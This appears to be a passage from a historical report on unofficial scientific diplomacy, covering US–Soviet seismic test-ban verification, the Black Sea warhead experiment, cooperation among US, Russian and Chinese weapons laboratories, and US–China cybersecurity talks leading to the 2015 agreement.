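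Officials also argued that seismic estimates were accurate only to within a factor of two, so a test that appeared to be 150 kilotons might be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that the chance of a 300-kiloton test appearing as 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and that it was equally likely to appear as 600 or more. A government planning to cheat could not count on its test being underestimated. Seismologists could also reduce the error by combining P waves with other seismic waves. Two independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and three to within 1.5. The other waves are weaker at long range, however, so the improvement depended on having stations inside the Soviet Union.

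### The 1986 agreement

Governments had discussed such stations since the sealed-station proposals of the 1960s. In 1979 the United States proposed an American station at Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted. The United States then withdrew because of the export controls it imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, got the idea of seismic monitoring while trying to count secret American tests. In the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), he recalls that he first wanted to put seismometers around the Nevada Test Site, but realised that nobody would pay for a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union. A colleague suggested monitoring in both countries. Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev, but the plan ended when a Soviet diplomat insisted that the letters also ask the United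 States to join Gorbachev's moratorium on testing. Another scientist, Frank von Hippel, then took up the subject with Velikhov, a leader of the Soviet scientists' committee against nuclear war, and Velikhov organised a workshop in Moscow in May 1986.

Cochran presented the proposal there on 22 May. Six days later Velikhov signed an agreement with Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, for three jointly staffed stations around each country's test site. DeWind and Cochran had briefed the State Department before they left. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, wrote back asking them to keep US policies in mind, and they took his letter as permission to go.

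Velikhov took a larger risk. Cochran recalls that Velikhov acted before he had all the approvals he needed and never got them, but party records show that he got the most important one. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated 9 July, endorsed the agreement, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet side and instructed the propaganda department to publicise the project in *Pravda* and on television. The first station opened the same day.

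The monitoring station nearly did not open. When the American team reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, it learned that it could not go near the test site. Cochran and a Soviet academician then negotiated a memorandum, which Velikhov also signed, stating that the research did not require recording weapons tests. This concession allowed the Soviet scientists to get permission from their superiors.

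The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) raised about $1 million in three weeks, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put first-year costs at $2.4 million. The donors included the MacArthur Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation and the Ploughshares Fund.

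### What the stations recorded

By the end of August 1986 the teams had set up stations at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They began with portable seismometers on the surface, many on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Meanwhile, Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres into granite, where high-frequency instruments would pick up less surface noise. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes equipment for recording everything from waves lasting an hour to vibrations of 100 cycles a second.

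The Soviet Union was not testing when the stations opened, but it resumed on 26 February 1987 and required the scientists to switch off their instruments around each test. A military official flew in a few days beforehand to see the equipment shut down and sealed, and restarting it required another visit. The Americans had trouble getting back to the stations, which stood idle about half the time over the next two months. They therefore missed the explosions whose size was in dispute. Cochran answered that the project's main purpose was to show that seismologists could detect secret tests. He added that the NRDC now received formal notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet government had not previously announced.

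The stations could still help with the yield dispute. A P wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as in the other direction, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Seismologists could compare how strongly a Nevada test registered near Semipalatinsk and at well-calibrated stations elsewhere, then estimate how much to correct the yield estimates for Soviet tests. In April 1987 Cochran said preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

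In September 1987 the joint team set off three chemical explosions of known size. Two shots of 9 tons had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, according to Khalturin and colleagues. For these magnitudes, the first Nevada formula in the table would give yields of 80 to 100 tons, while the matching Semipalatinsk formula gives 14 to 16. The comparison is rough because both formulas describe far larger nuclear explosions, but the Nevada result is again much further from the true yield. The third shot, of 20 tons, blew out of the ground and had a magnitude of only 2.7, so a seismologist also needs to know how well an explosion was contained.

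Muffled explosions were a harder problem for seismologists. A country might hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can weaken low-frequency waves by a factor of about 70 but high-frequency waves by a factor of only about seven. This is why the project's scientists studied high frequencies so closely. In July 1986 the Karkaralinsk station recorded a disturbance 626 kilometres away with clear signals up to at least 30 cycles a second, which suggested that high-frequency waves travelled well in the region.

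That did not settle whether anyone could verify a total ban. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a paper for a scientific colloquium, presents the OTA's conclusions at length. Existing stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Most experts thought a good network inside the country could monitor a limit of about 5 kilotons, though estimates of the lowest reliable limit ranged from 1 to 10. At lower yields, a muffled test looks much like everyday mine blasting. The paper's answer to this problem was partly political. Developing a weapon took five to ten tests on average, and a government that conducted them in secret caverns would risk discovery by satellites, spies or inspectors for little military gain.

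### Congress and the administration

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council credited the vote to its project, which several moderate representatives had seen as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The council was judging its own work, and Gorbachev's moratorium, by then a year old, had also put pressure on Congress. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. The House later voted for similar limits, but the Senate rejected them.

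The Reagan administration objected to the project and to seismology as a method. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, publicly criticised the NRDC. Five Soviet seismologists applied to visit the proposed American sites in September 1986. The administration delayed their visas, then said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred instrument, CORRTEX. Moscow refused, so the scientists spent their seven days in La Jolla, California, choosing sites from slides, maps and rock samples. They picked two in Nevada and one in California. Cochran complained that Americans had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

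CORRTEX uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within 30 per cent for tests above 50 kilotons and called it more direct than seismology. Critics answered that both methods infer yield from the movement of rock, and that misjudging the distance to the bomb by one metre could change a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons. The OTA concluded that CORRTEX would do no better than well-calibrated seismic stations. Administration witnesses told a House committee that the OTA study was flawed, but twice failed to supply technical evidence.

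Critics mainly objected that CORRTEX was useless against secret tests, because inspectors need to know in advance where the bomb will be. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban, wrote in 1988 that some in government regarded these limitations as "virtues", since work on CORRTEX would slow progress towards a ban. His statement is stronger evidence of motive than anything the NRDC said, although he was describing the views of some colleagues, not official policy.

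The administration also turned down a chance to collect data that might have settled the argument. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, and a year later the administration complained that there was too little data to support seismologists' claims.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to resume negotiations on testing, beginning with verification of the 1974 treaty. At the Washington summit that December, they agreed to try out their methods on a pair of real tests, according to a statement by Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988). These tests became the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with scientists from both countries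 measuring each.

The Nevada test embarrassed the advocates of CORRTEX. According to press reports, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. Soviet seismic stations measured 140, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had detected an American "violation". US officials said the yield was below 150, and the excess was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. But the officials had been slow to make the same allowance for Soviet tests.

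The experiments also let seismologists check their formulas for estimating yield. According to the National Academies, the two tests validated the separate formulas for Nevada and Semipalatinsk. A Soviet journal provided further support in 1989 by publishing yields for many past tests. A Norwegian station had recorded waves that travelled through the earth's crust from four of those tests, and all four seismic estimates were within 30 per cent of the published yields. NORSAR (1989), the institute that ran the station, concluded that these waves could give very accurate yield estimates, although the sample was small and the published yields came from the Soviet Union itself.

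In February 1990 the US government softened its accusation, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The two sides completed new verification rules, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes ratification to the success of the official experiment.

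Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the NRDC project, that the project got stalled negotiations moving. The chronology weakens their claim. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April 1986, before the Moscow workshop, and the official experiment tested the method he wanted. His administration could have reached the same agreement without any private seismologists.

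The project had a clearer effect on the building of permanent stations. After the Soviet Union let the NRDC in, the university consortium IRIS negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet academy, and a joint programme that included the US Geological Survey began in April 1988. By 1993 the programme was running 11 stations in the former Soviet Union and installing more. Paine, then an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that moved the NRDC's project to the Air Force, which paid the Scripps team to continue.

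### A warhead on the Black Sea

In April 1988 Velikhov visited Nevada to see the American stations. On the flight back east, he and Cochran decided to work next on nuclear weapons at sea. Long-range cruise missiles on ships had become an obstacle in official talks on strategic weapons, partly because critics said nobody could verify a ban on them. The two governments had agreed in December 1987 to experiment with ways to verify one. Cochran (1989) complained that the United States had done nothing about this and that it had opposed the private experiment.

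Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a nuclear warhead. One academician claimed that his instruments could do so from kilometres away, whereas a joint group of American and Soviet physicists calculated a range of tens of metres for an unshielded warhead. A test required a real warhead, and Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that Gorbachev ordered the military to provide one over the strenuous objections of Yulii Khariton, who directed a weapons laboratory. Khariton himself told von Hippel this a few years later.

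On 5 July 1989 the scientists carried out seven experiments on and around the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. The navy had left only one nuclear missile in the ship's launch tubes. Cochran's team placed a germanium detector, which measures the energy of gamma rays precisely, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Different radioactive materials emit gamma rays of different energies, so the detector could identify the materials inside. The Soviet hosts allowed ten minutes and had a KGB officer enforce the limit, but the Americans added "calibration" periods and collected about 24 minutes of data.

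The readings revealed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990) that the detector could have identified them from 4 metres. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes a Soviet neutron detector carried by a ship-based helicopter. By Cochran's account, it found the warhead from about 70 metres. Another Soviet instrument, on a vessel alongside, could not separate the warhead's radiation from that of the ship's steel. A third had worked at 40 feet in port but detected nothing from the shore at Yalta.

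These results confirmed the physicists' estimate, but the missile sat above deck in an unshielded tube. The scientists agreed that a warhead behind shielding or near a ship's reactor would be very hard or impossible to detect, so a navy could easily evade inspection. Cochran said in 2026 that he had known beforehand that such detectors could not verify a ban, and had used the debate as a chance to do the experiment.

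Inspection also carried a risk for the warhead's owner. Fetter and colleagues wrote that their measurements did not reveal detailed design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran later heard that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the readings with a library of US designs and worked out the warhead's general type. He did not think this harmed Soviet security, though a weapon's owner might reasonably be more cautious.

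Cochran told Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that Moscow seemed ready to take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships if Washington did the same. Powell rejected the idea in December 1989. He wrote that storing the weapons ashore did not suit naval operations, that reloading them in a crisis might alarm an adversary, and that there was no effective way to verify a ban. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the American weapons anyway. Gorbachev responded in kind the next week, and neither government asked to inspect the other's ships.

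## How US weapons laboratories worked with Russian and Chinese counterparts

American and Soviet nuclear weapons scientists first met in person during the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Some of them then worked together for more than two decades on physics, warhead safety and, above all, protecting the uranium and plutonium left over from the Cold War. American laboratories began a much smaller exchange with China in the mid-1990s, but it stopped in 1999 amid accusations of espionage.

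Unlike Cochran and his colleagues, these scientists worked in state weapons programmes and needed permission to talk, so their contacts were not quite Track II. But in the years when cooperation went best, scientists rather than diplomats chose the projects and settled the details.

### The directors' visits of 1992

Siegfried Hecker ran Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Soviet colleagues had already invited Americans to Sarov and Snezhinsk, closed cities that housed the Soviet design laboratories and did not appear on Soviet maps. But Hecker (2017) recalls getting little support in Washington for joint research until late 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and President George H. W. Bush began to worry that its weapons designers would take their knowledge abroad. That December, Hecker suggested asking the Russian directors what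 it would take "to keep your guys home", according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Renewing ties among American and Russian nuclear scientists*.

Energy Secretary James Watkins agreed. The two Russian directors visited Livermore and Los Alamos from 10 to 14 February 1992, and their American counterparts visited Sarov and Snezhinsk from 23 to 29 February, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. Khariton, who had objected to lending a warhead for the Black Sea experiment, met Hecker at the airport.

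At first Watkins allowed only pure science, because the two governments were already negotiating over nuclear security. That October, Los Alamos and Sarov signed a contract for experiments with powerful electrical pulses and very strong magnetic fields, as Talmadge describes in *Striking a Balance*, a 2005 study based partly on interviews with participants. In late 1993 FedEx delivered a Russian explosive device to Los Alamos. The scientists used it to study superconductors in a magnetic field, according to *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, an article from a Stanford research centre. Sarov and Los Alamos eventually carried out more than 25 series of experiments, which led to over 400 papers, according to the James Martin Center's *Science Collaboration*.

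Although this research was close to weapons physics, Hecker thought it was a safe place to start because the Russians "knew every bit as much about nuclear weapons as we did". The Americans had to guard particular secrets but not their general scientific knowledge. Scientists on both sides also wanted to do the experiments, whereas the US government mainly wanted to prevent thefts and accidents.

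### Securing uranium and plutonium

Terrorists could build a bomb with as little as 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) cites a 2013 estimate that Russia holds at least 617,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 120,000 kilograms of plutonium. Protecting these materials requires fences, sensors and strong doors; seals and badges to control access; and accurate records of their quantity and location.

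In November 1991 Congress set aside $400 million to help secure the Soviet arsenal, of which about $10 million went to protecting nuclear material. Officials then negotiated for nearly two years. According to a senior American official, committees in Washington prepared each message, so the two sides had about one significant exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to improve security on a production line at Elektrostal, near Moscow, that handled uranium unsuitable for weapons, but thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same site got no new protection.

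In April 1994, Charles Curtis, a new under secretary of energy, let the laboratories try. Sarov's scientists got approval from Moscow after a weekend of telephone calls, and within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing contracts. Another contract covered Building 116 at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, where only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected highly enriched uranium. The scientists had largely finished a new security system for the building by the end of the year. Talmadge puts the cost of this first stage at less than $2 million.

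The Russians saw a system they had helped design, with equipment from both countries. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, liked Sarov's demonstration so much that he had it moved to his ministry and showed it to other officials. American funding for nuclear material security rose from more than $40 million in 1995 to almost $115 million in 1997.

By then the laboratories and the officials were running separate programmes. Talmadge rated each site by the type and amount of nuclear material it held.

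| Importance of the material | Sites in the laboratories' programme | Sites in the governments' programme |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 | 7 |
| Low | 0 | 9 |

Talmadge takes this as evidence that the scientists' approach worked better. The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, because their programme dealt mainly with civilian sites, while the laboratories' programme dealt mainly with military ones. The events of 1992 to 1994 are better evidence, since the scientists quickly reached weapons-usable material that officials had failed to get on the agenda.

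The hardest problem was proving that the Russians used American equipment properly in buildings that Russian law closed to foreigners. In 1995 the scientists agreed on "assurances", which included signed certificates, technical reports, and photographs and videotape of the equipment in use. This allowed work to begin in the most sensitive buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk.

The scientists also had a tentative plan for Russia's four warhead assembly plants, which held very large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. When the two governments decided to write a joint report for their presidents, American officials insisted on including the plan before the Russian scientists had persuaded their government to accept it. Russian officials rejected the plan, and the scientists needed about two years to revive it.

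### Warhead safety

Russian weapons officials asked for help with warhead safety and security in November 1991, according to *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*. In May 1992, American engineers showed them armoured Kevlar blankets that could stop a bullet. An agreement signed in December 1994 allowed specialists to exchange technical information on protecting warheads, and they met under it from 1995 to 2005. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they added more than 36 projects on nuclear terrorism, according to the James Martin Center's *Nuclear Weapons*.

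Hecker (2023) writes in *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of the participants' history *Doomed to Cooperate*, that these contacts made each country more confident that the other was looking after its stockpile, without either giving up secrets. This transparency was modest because it depended on what specialists chose to tell each other rather than on inspection.

### The struggle over who was in charge

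In 1997 mid-level officials at the Energy Department merged the two nuclear material programmes and took control from the laboratories. They did so because scientists had picked sites without an overall plan, sometimes chose projects to build trust rather than to protect material, and sometimes promoted their own laboratories' products. The department also had to answer to Congress for a budget that had grown enormously.

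But the officials wrote new standards without consulting any Russians, applied them to work already under way, and froze or canceled some projects as a result. In 1999 they demanded physical access to the most sensitive Russian sites, although Russian law forbade it and the department had accepted assurances in writing. When Russia refused, the department stopped signing contracts for Sarov, Snezhinsk and the four assembly plants.

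Russia was also becoming less willing to cooperate. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, and the security service, the FSB, gained influence under Vladimir Putin. Scientists had earlier brought FSB officers into their planning, which made a later veto less likely. Now officials negotiated without them, and the FSB suspected that the whole programme was a cover for spying.

A separate programme with the Russian navy had few of these disputes. Four American specialists, each from a different laboratory, ran it with Russian partners who insisted on keeping the same team. By January 2001 the Americans could enter every building at the navy's fuel sites, but they were shut out of 73 per cent of buildings at the weapons laboratories. A fuel store has fewer secrets than a design laboratory, which probably explains some of the difference. Another common explanation is that thefts of naval fuel had frightened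 the navy into cooperating. Talmadge answers that equally serious thefts elsewhere did not have that effect, and gives more weight to the programme's small budget, which made it hardly worth a bureaucratic fight, and to a powerful US senator who protected it.

### What it achieved and how it ended

Counts of protected buildings make progress look faster than it was. By February 2000 the Energy Department had finished security systems in 113 of the 332 buildings that needed them in Russia and other former Soviet states. These buildings held only about 7 per cent of the nuclear material, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. A year later, completed systems protected 14 per cent of the material at risk in Russia, and partial systems protected another 18 per cent. In 2007 GAO criticised the department for counting buildings as "secured" when they still needed major work.

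American project teams regularly rated how well 25 Russian sites could maintain their security systems. Between a 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly made from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Some sites still lacked finished fences or radiation monitors when the work stopped. GAO puts American spending on these projects in Russia at more than $1 billion, while the James Martin Center's *Nuclear Materials* gives roughly $4 billion for the programme over 20 years.

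Hecker points out that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon and that very little nuclear material went missing. He credits the laboratories' cooperation, but most of the material still lacked American-funded protection in 2001, so the low losses in the most dangerous years must have been due in large part to Russian guards or luck.

The cooperation ended in stages. The warhead exchange stopped in 2005. Irvin Lindemuth, a Los Alamos physicist who worked on the joint experiments, warned in an article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative that Russia could become reluctant to cooperate in other programmes because the United States had turned down Russian scientific proposals and broken promises to expand the research. In 2013 Russia announced that it regarded joint work at its sites as essentially complete. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped their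 weapons scientists from meeting. Russia wanted scientific cooperation without help on security, but the United States was still willing to work on security and withheld approval for the science. In December 2014, Russia ended nearly all of the remaining security work.

### The exchange with China

American weapons scientists had visited China in the 1980s, when both countries regarded the Soviet Union as a threat. In 1994 the State Department asked the laboratories to renew contact. It wanted China to join the treaty banning all nuclear tests, and suspected Chinese organisations of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme. The laboratories' directors proposed a technical exchange in January 1995, and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, accepted.

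At its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each of three American laboratories, and each country covered its own costs. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) calls it unofficial because no government officials took part in the exchanges, but a committee of American agencies approved every subject in advance.

The organisers took precautions against espionage from the start. Chinese visitors could not enter areas where classified work took place, except for a director's office on formal occasions. Americans travelling to China stayed in a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before they left and questioned them when they returned.

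In August 1997 the laboratories held a workshop in Beijing on controlling nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. One representative of their academy concluded that the academy should advise on export controls, because its members knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us". In July 1998, near Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a complete security system for nuclear material. China provided the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied the sensors, alarm displays and accounting software.

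China also refused some proposals. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mine blasts. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might help others work out the yields of those tests. It had reason to worry, because American visitors to the Lop Nur test site had learned about the depth and geology of its tunnels, which later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association.

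### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That autumn it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The committee's main conclusions appeared in January 1999, and a declassified report followed on 25 May, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999).

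The committee alleged that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles, and that it would use this information in its next generation of weapons. It also said that secrets had reached China through the laboratory exchanges.

The public evidence supported much less. A Chinese agent had approached the CIA unprompted and handed over a classified Chinese document with information about the W-88, a compact warhead carried on American submarines. The document suggested that China had obtained secret information but did not show where the leak had occurred. China had also acquired design data on the neutron bomb. American intelligence agencies assessed the damage themselves, and a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed their assessment. The agencies could not tell whether China had any blueprints, or how much of its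 designers' progress came from spying, scientific contacts, published material or their own work.

Security at the Energy Department was poor, however. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential panel led by former senator Warren Rudman reported that department staff had resisted even a presidential order to improve it.

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) gave the most detailed technical reply in *The Cox Committee Report*. They argued that stolen data would not let China field a new warhead without testing it, and noted that China had signed the treaty banning tests. Computer codes for weapons design would not remove the need for tests, because they contain many measured values that hold only for particular uses. Smaller warheads could help China build mobile missiles, but missiles that can survive an attack give a country less reason to fire first.

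Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised several presidents, wrote in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee offered no evidence that laboratory visits had leaked classified information. The committee's chapter on stolen warhead designs cited a meeting between China's premier and visiting American scientists, but Panofsky had attended that meeting, and the discussion was entirely about unclassified particle physics.

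These critics had a stake in the dispute. Panofsky had long worked with Chinese physicists, and Marco Di Capua, who wrote the chapter on the exchanges, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore. Johnston and colleagues also conceded that the classified version might contain evidence they had not seen. The intelligence agencies' uncertainty neither implicates nor clears the scientific contacts. But the burden of proof was on the committee, which made the accusation and published nothing that connected a stolen secret to the exchange programme.

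The affair ended the programme. In late 1998 the two sides identified new projects, including seismic work with the Chinese institute that had earlier refused. In February 1999 that institute said the work would have to wait for a better time. A senior Chinese arms control official then cancelled a visit to an American laboratory because he thought his presence would inflame feelings further, and China called off other activities.

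### Cooperating without giving away secrets

In both countries, the scientists did best with tasks that didn't require them to reveal their main secrets. For example, someone can design a good lock for a plutonium store without knowing how the warhead works. When a task came too close to a secret, the scientists had to find another method, as they did with assurances, or abandon the task.

It also helped if neither side seemed to have much to learn from the other's secrets. Hecker could argue this about Russia, but it was harder to argue about China. China had carried out only about 5 per cent as many nuclear tests as the United States, so Americans could more easily believe that China would gain more from any contact. The same suspicion affects talks on AI, where know-how can be commercially valuable as well as dangerous.

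Careful security rules could protect information, but they could not protect a programme from political opposition. The China exchange had stricter controls than its critics suggested, yet it collapsed once Congress treated contact with Chinese scientists as a danger. The Russian programme lasted longer, partly because senior officials in both countries saw unprotected uranium as an immediate danger and were willing to defend the people working on the programme.

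Official cooperation with China on nuclear security later resumed, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed that work too, according to NTI, an American non-profit that tries to reduce nuclear and biological threats. In July 2026 NTI helped bring Chinese and American experts to the centre for an unofficial dialogue.

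## Unofficial US–China talks on cybersecurity and biosecurity

Accusations of espionage ended the laboratory exchange with China in 1999. In 2009, American and Chinese experts began unofficial talks on cybersecurity, with espionage as one of the main subjects. In 2021, a smaller group drew up principles of conduct for biologists. Both fields resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, because private companies own much of the technology in them.

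### The cyber dialogue

China proposed the cybersecurity talks in 2009 to counter growing American complaints about hacking, according to *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a study by the American research organisation RAND. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, led the American side, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, led the Chinese side. They first met in December 2009 and had held nine sessions by February 2015.

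As more serving officials joined, the talks became Track 1.5. In May 2011 the American delegation included people from the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security, according to CSIS (2011). The Chinese delegation included people from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

*US and China engage in cyber war games* (Mail & Guardian, 2012) describes two exercises that the think tanks also ran in 2011. In the first, each side explained what it would do if hit by a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, which had disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, each side knew the attack had come from the other. James Lewis of CSIS, who organised the exercises, said the first went well and the second "not so well". Officials began as observers but ended up taking part.

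The think tanks published a joint text in 2012 that listed areas of agreement and unresolved questions. *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying* (Lemos, 2012) reports that the participants agreed that both countries would benefit from restricting cyberweapons and cooperating to secure networks. They also discussed attacks by third parties and the lack of reliable channels for communicating in a crisis, but did not agree on any limit to espionage. The think tanks wrote in the joint text that their agreements had "directly promoted" cooperation between the two countries, though this was an assessment of their own work.

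Adam Segal, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, attended the session that June. In *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, he describes "worrying confusion" over how many hotlines the two governments had. There were at least two, and the Americans thought neither worked. At least one Chinese analyst seemed to treat everything in American newspapers as official policy. The analyst cited a report that the State Department had hacked al-Qaeda websites in Yemen, but the department had bought advertisements.

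Clearing up mistakes like this was useful, but it did not change what either side wanted. RAND found that after six years, participants were mostly still stating the same positions. Chinese delegates said the United States dominated the internet and therefore had little to complain about. They understood that Americans objected to the theft of company secrets, but would not say whether such theft was less legitimate than spying on governments.

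### The commitment of 2015

Official talks began in July 2013 with the first meeting of a cyber working group, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Meet on Cybersecurity*. An article in China-US Focus lists four years of informal dialogue, including the CSIS series, among the developments that preceded it. The informal talks may have prepared officials for the working group, since some had already discussed the same subjects with their counterparts. Events had also made the issue urgent. In February 2013 an American security company had published evidence that a PLA unit was stealing from foreign companies, and President Barack Obama was preparing to raise the subject with Xi Jinping at their June summit.

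In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers for hacking American companies and a trade union. China withdrew from the working group, and the two governments held no further official talks on cybersecurity until December 2015, according to The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016).

The unofficial dialogue, which had paused when the official talks began, resumed in February 2015 while those talks were suspended. RAND's researchers interviewed Chinese officials, officers and scholars in Beijing that year. In public, China flatly denied stealing commercial secrets, but only one interviewee flatly denied it in private, and two seemed to admit it by arguing that Americans exaggerated how much the theft had helped China's economy. Many insisted that official talks could not restart while Chinese officers were under US indictment. Some suggested creating a new forum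 with a different name to get around this.

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in Washington on 25 September 2015 to set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, along with a hotline and a group of senior experts. They also agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. The commitment did not cover spying for national security, which the United States regarded as legitimate and practised itself.

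The unofficial talks probably did not produce this commitment. Chinese delegates had resisted the distinction between commercial and political spying for years, although the talks had made the American complaint familiar and the new forum matches what RAND heard in Beijing. RAND's interviewees also struggled to name any substantial concession that China wanted in return, so there was little to bargain with. Meanwhile, the United States had begun to threaten penalties. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and a week before Xi's visit he said publicly that the government was preparing measures against China.

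### Whether China kept its promise

The best-known figures come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American cybersecurity company FireEye. The company studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful break-ins by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 into American networks.

FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* reports just over 30 active operations in early 2015 and about two dozen around the time of the presidents' agreement. If the two sets of figures are comparable, about two-thirds of the fall came before the agreement. FireEye also noticed a drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought China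 might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment.

These figures are limited because FireEye saw mainly what happened on its own customers' networks and could have missed better-hidden intrusions. Some hackers may also have moved to other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. Thirteen groups also kept breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy the software. FireEye pointed out that such data could have military or commercial uses, so an outsider could not easily tell whether taking it broke the agreement.

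Analysts disagree about why the intrusions fell. FireEye attributed the decline partly to Xi's military reforms, which brought scattered hacking units under central control, and his campaign against officers who used state resources for themselves. The timing supports only part of this explanation. Xi began the campaign before the decline, but he did not put cyber operations under a new branch of the armed forces until 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had occurred.

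The indictments fit the timing better, because they came in May 2014 and the decline began in the middle of that year. Some Obama administration officials saw the decline as proof that their policy had worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. But a commentary in Lawfare argued that the United States had not imposed heavy penalties on China. It suggested that the indictments had instead shown Xi's government what some of its own units were doing, which helped him control them.

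The agreement and the reorganisation may also have reinforced each other. According to the EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal*, Xi reportedly used the agreement to push for reform in the PLA and the intelligence services. The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test* reported that most experts thought the agreement had made some difference but could not say how much. The agreement cannot explain why the decline began, but it may explain part of the later fall from about two dozen operations to a handful, though the threat of sanctions and the reorganisation were also factors in the same months.

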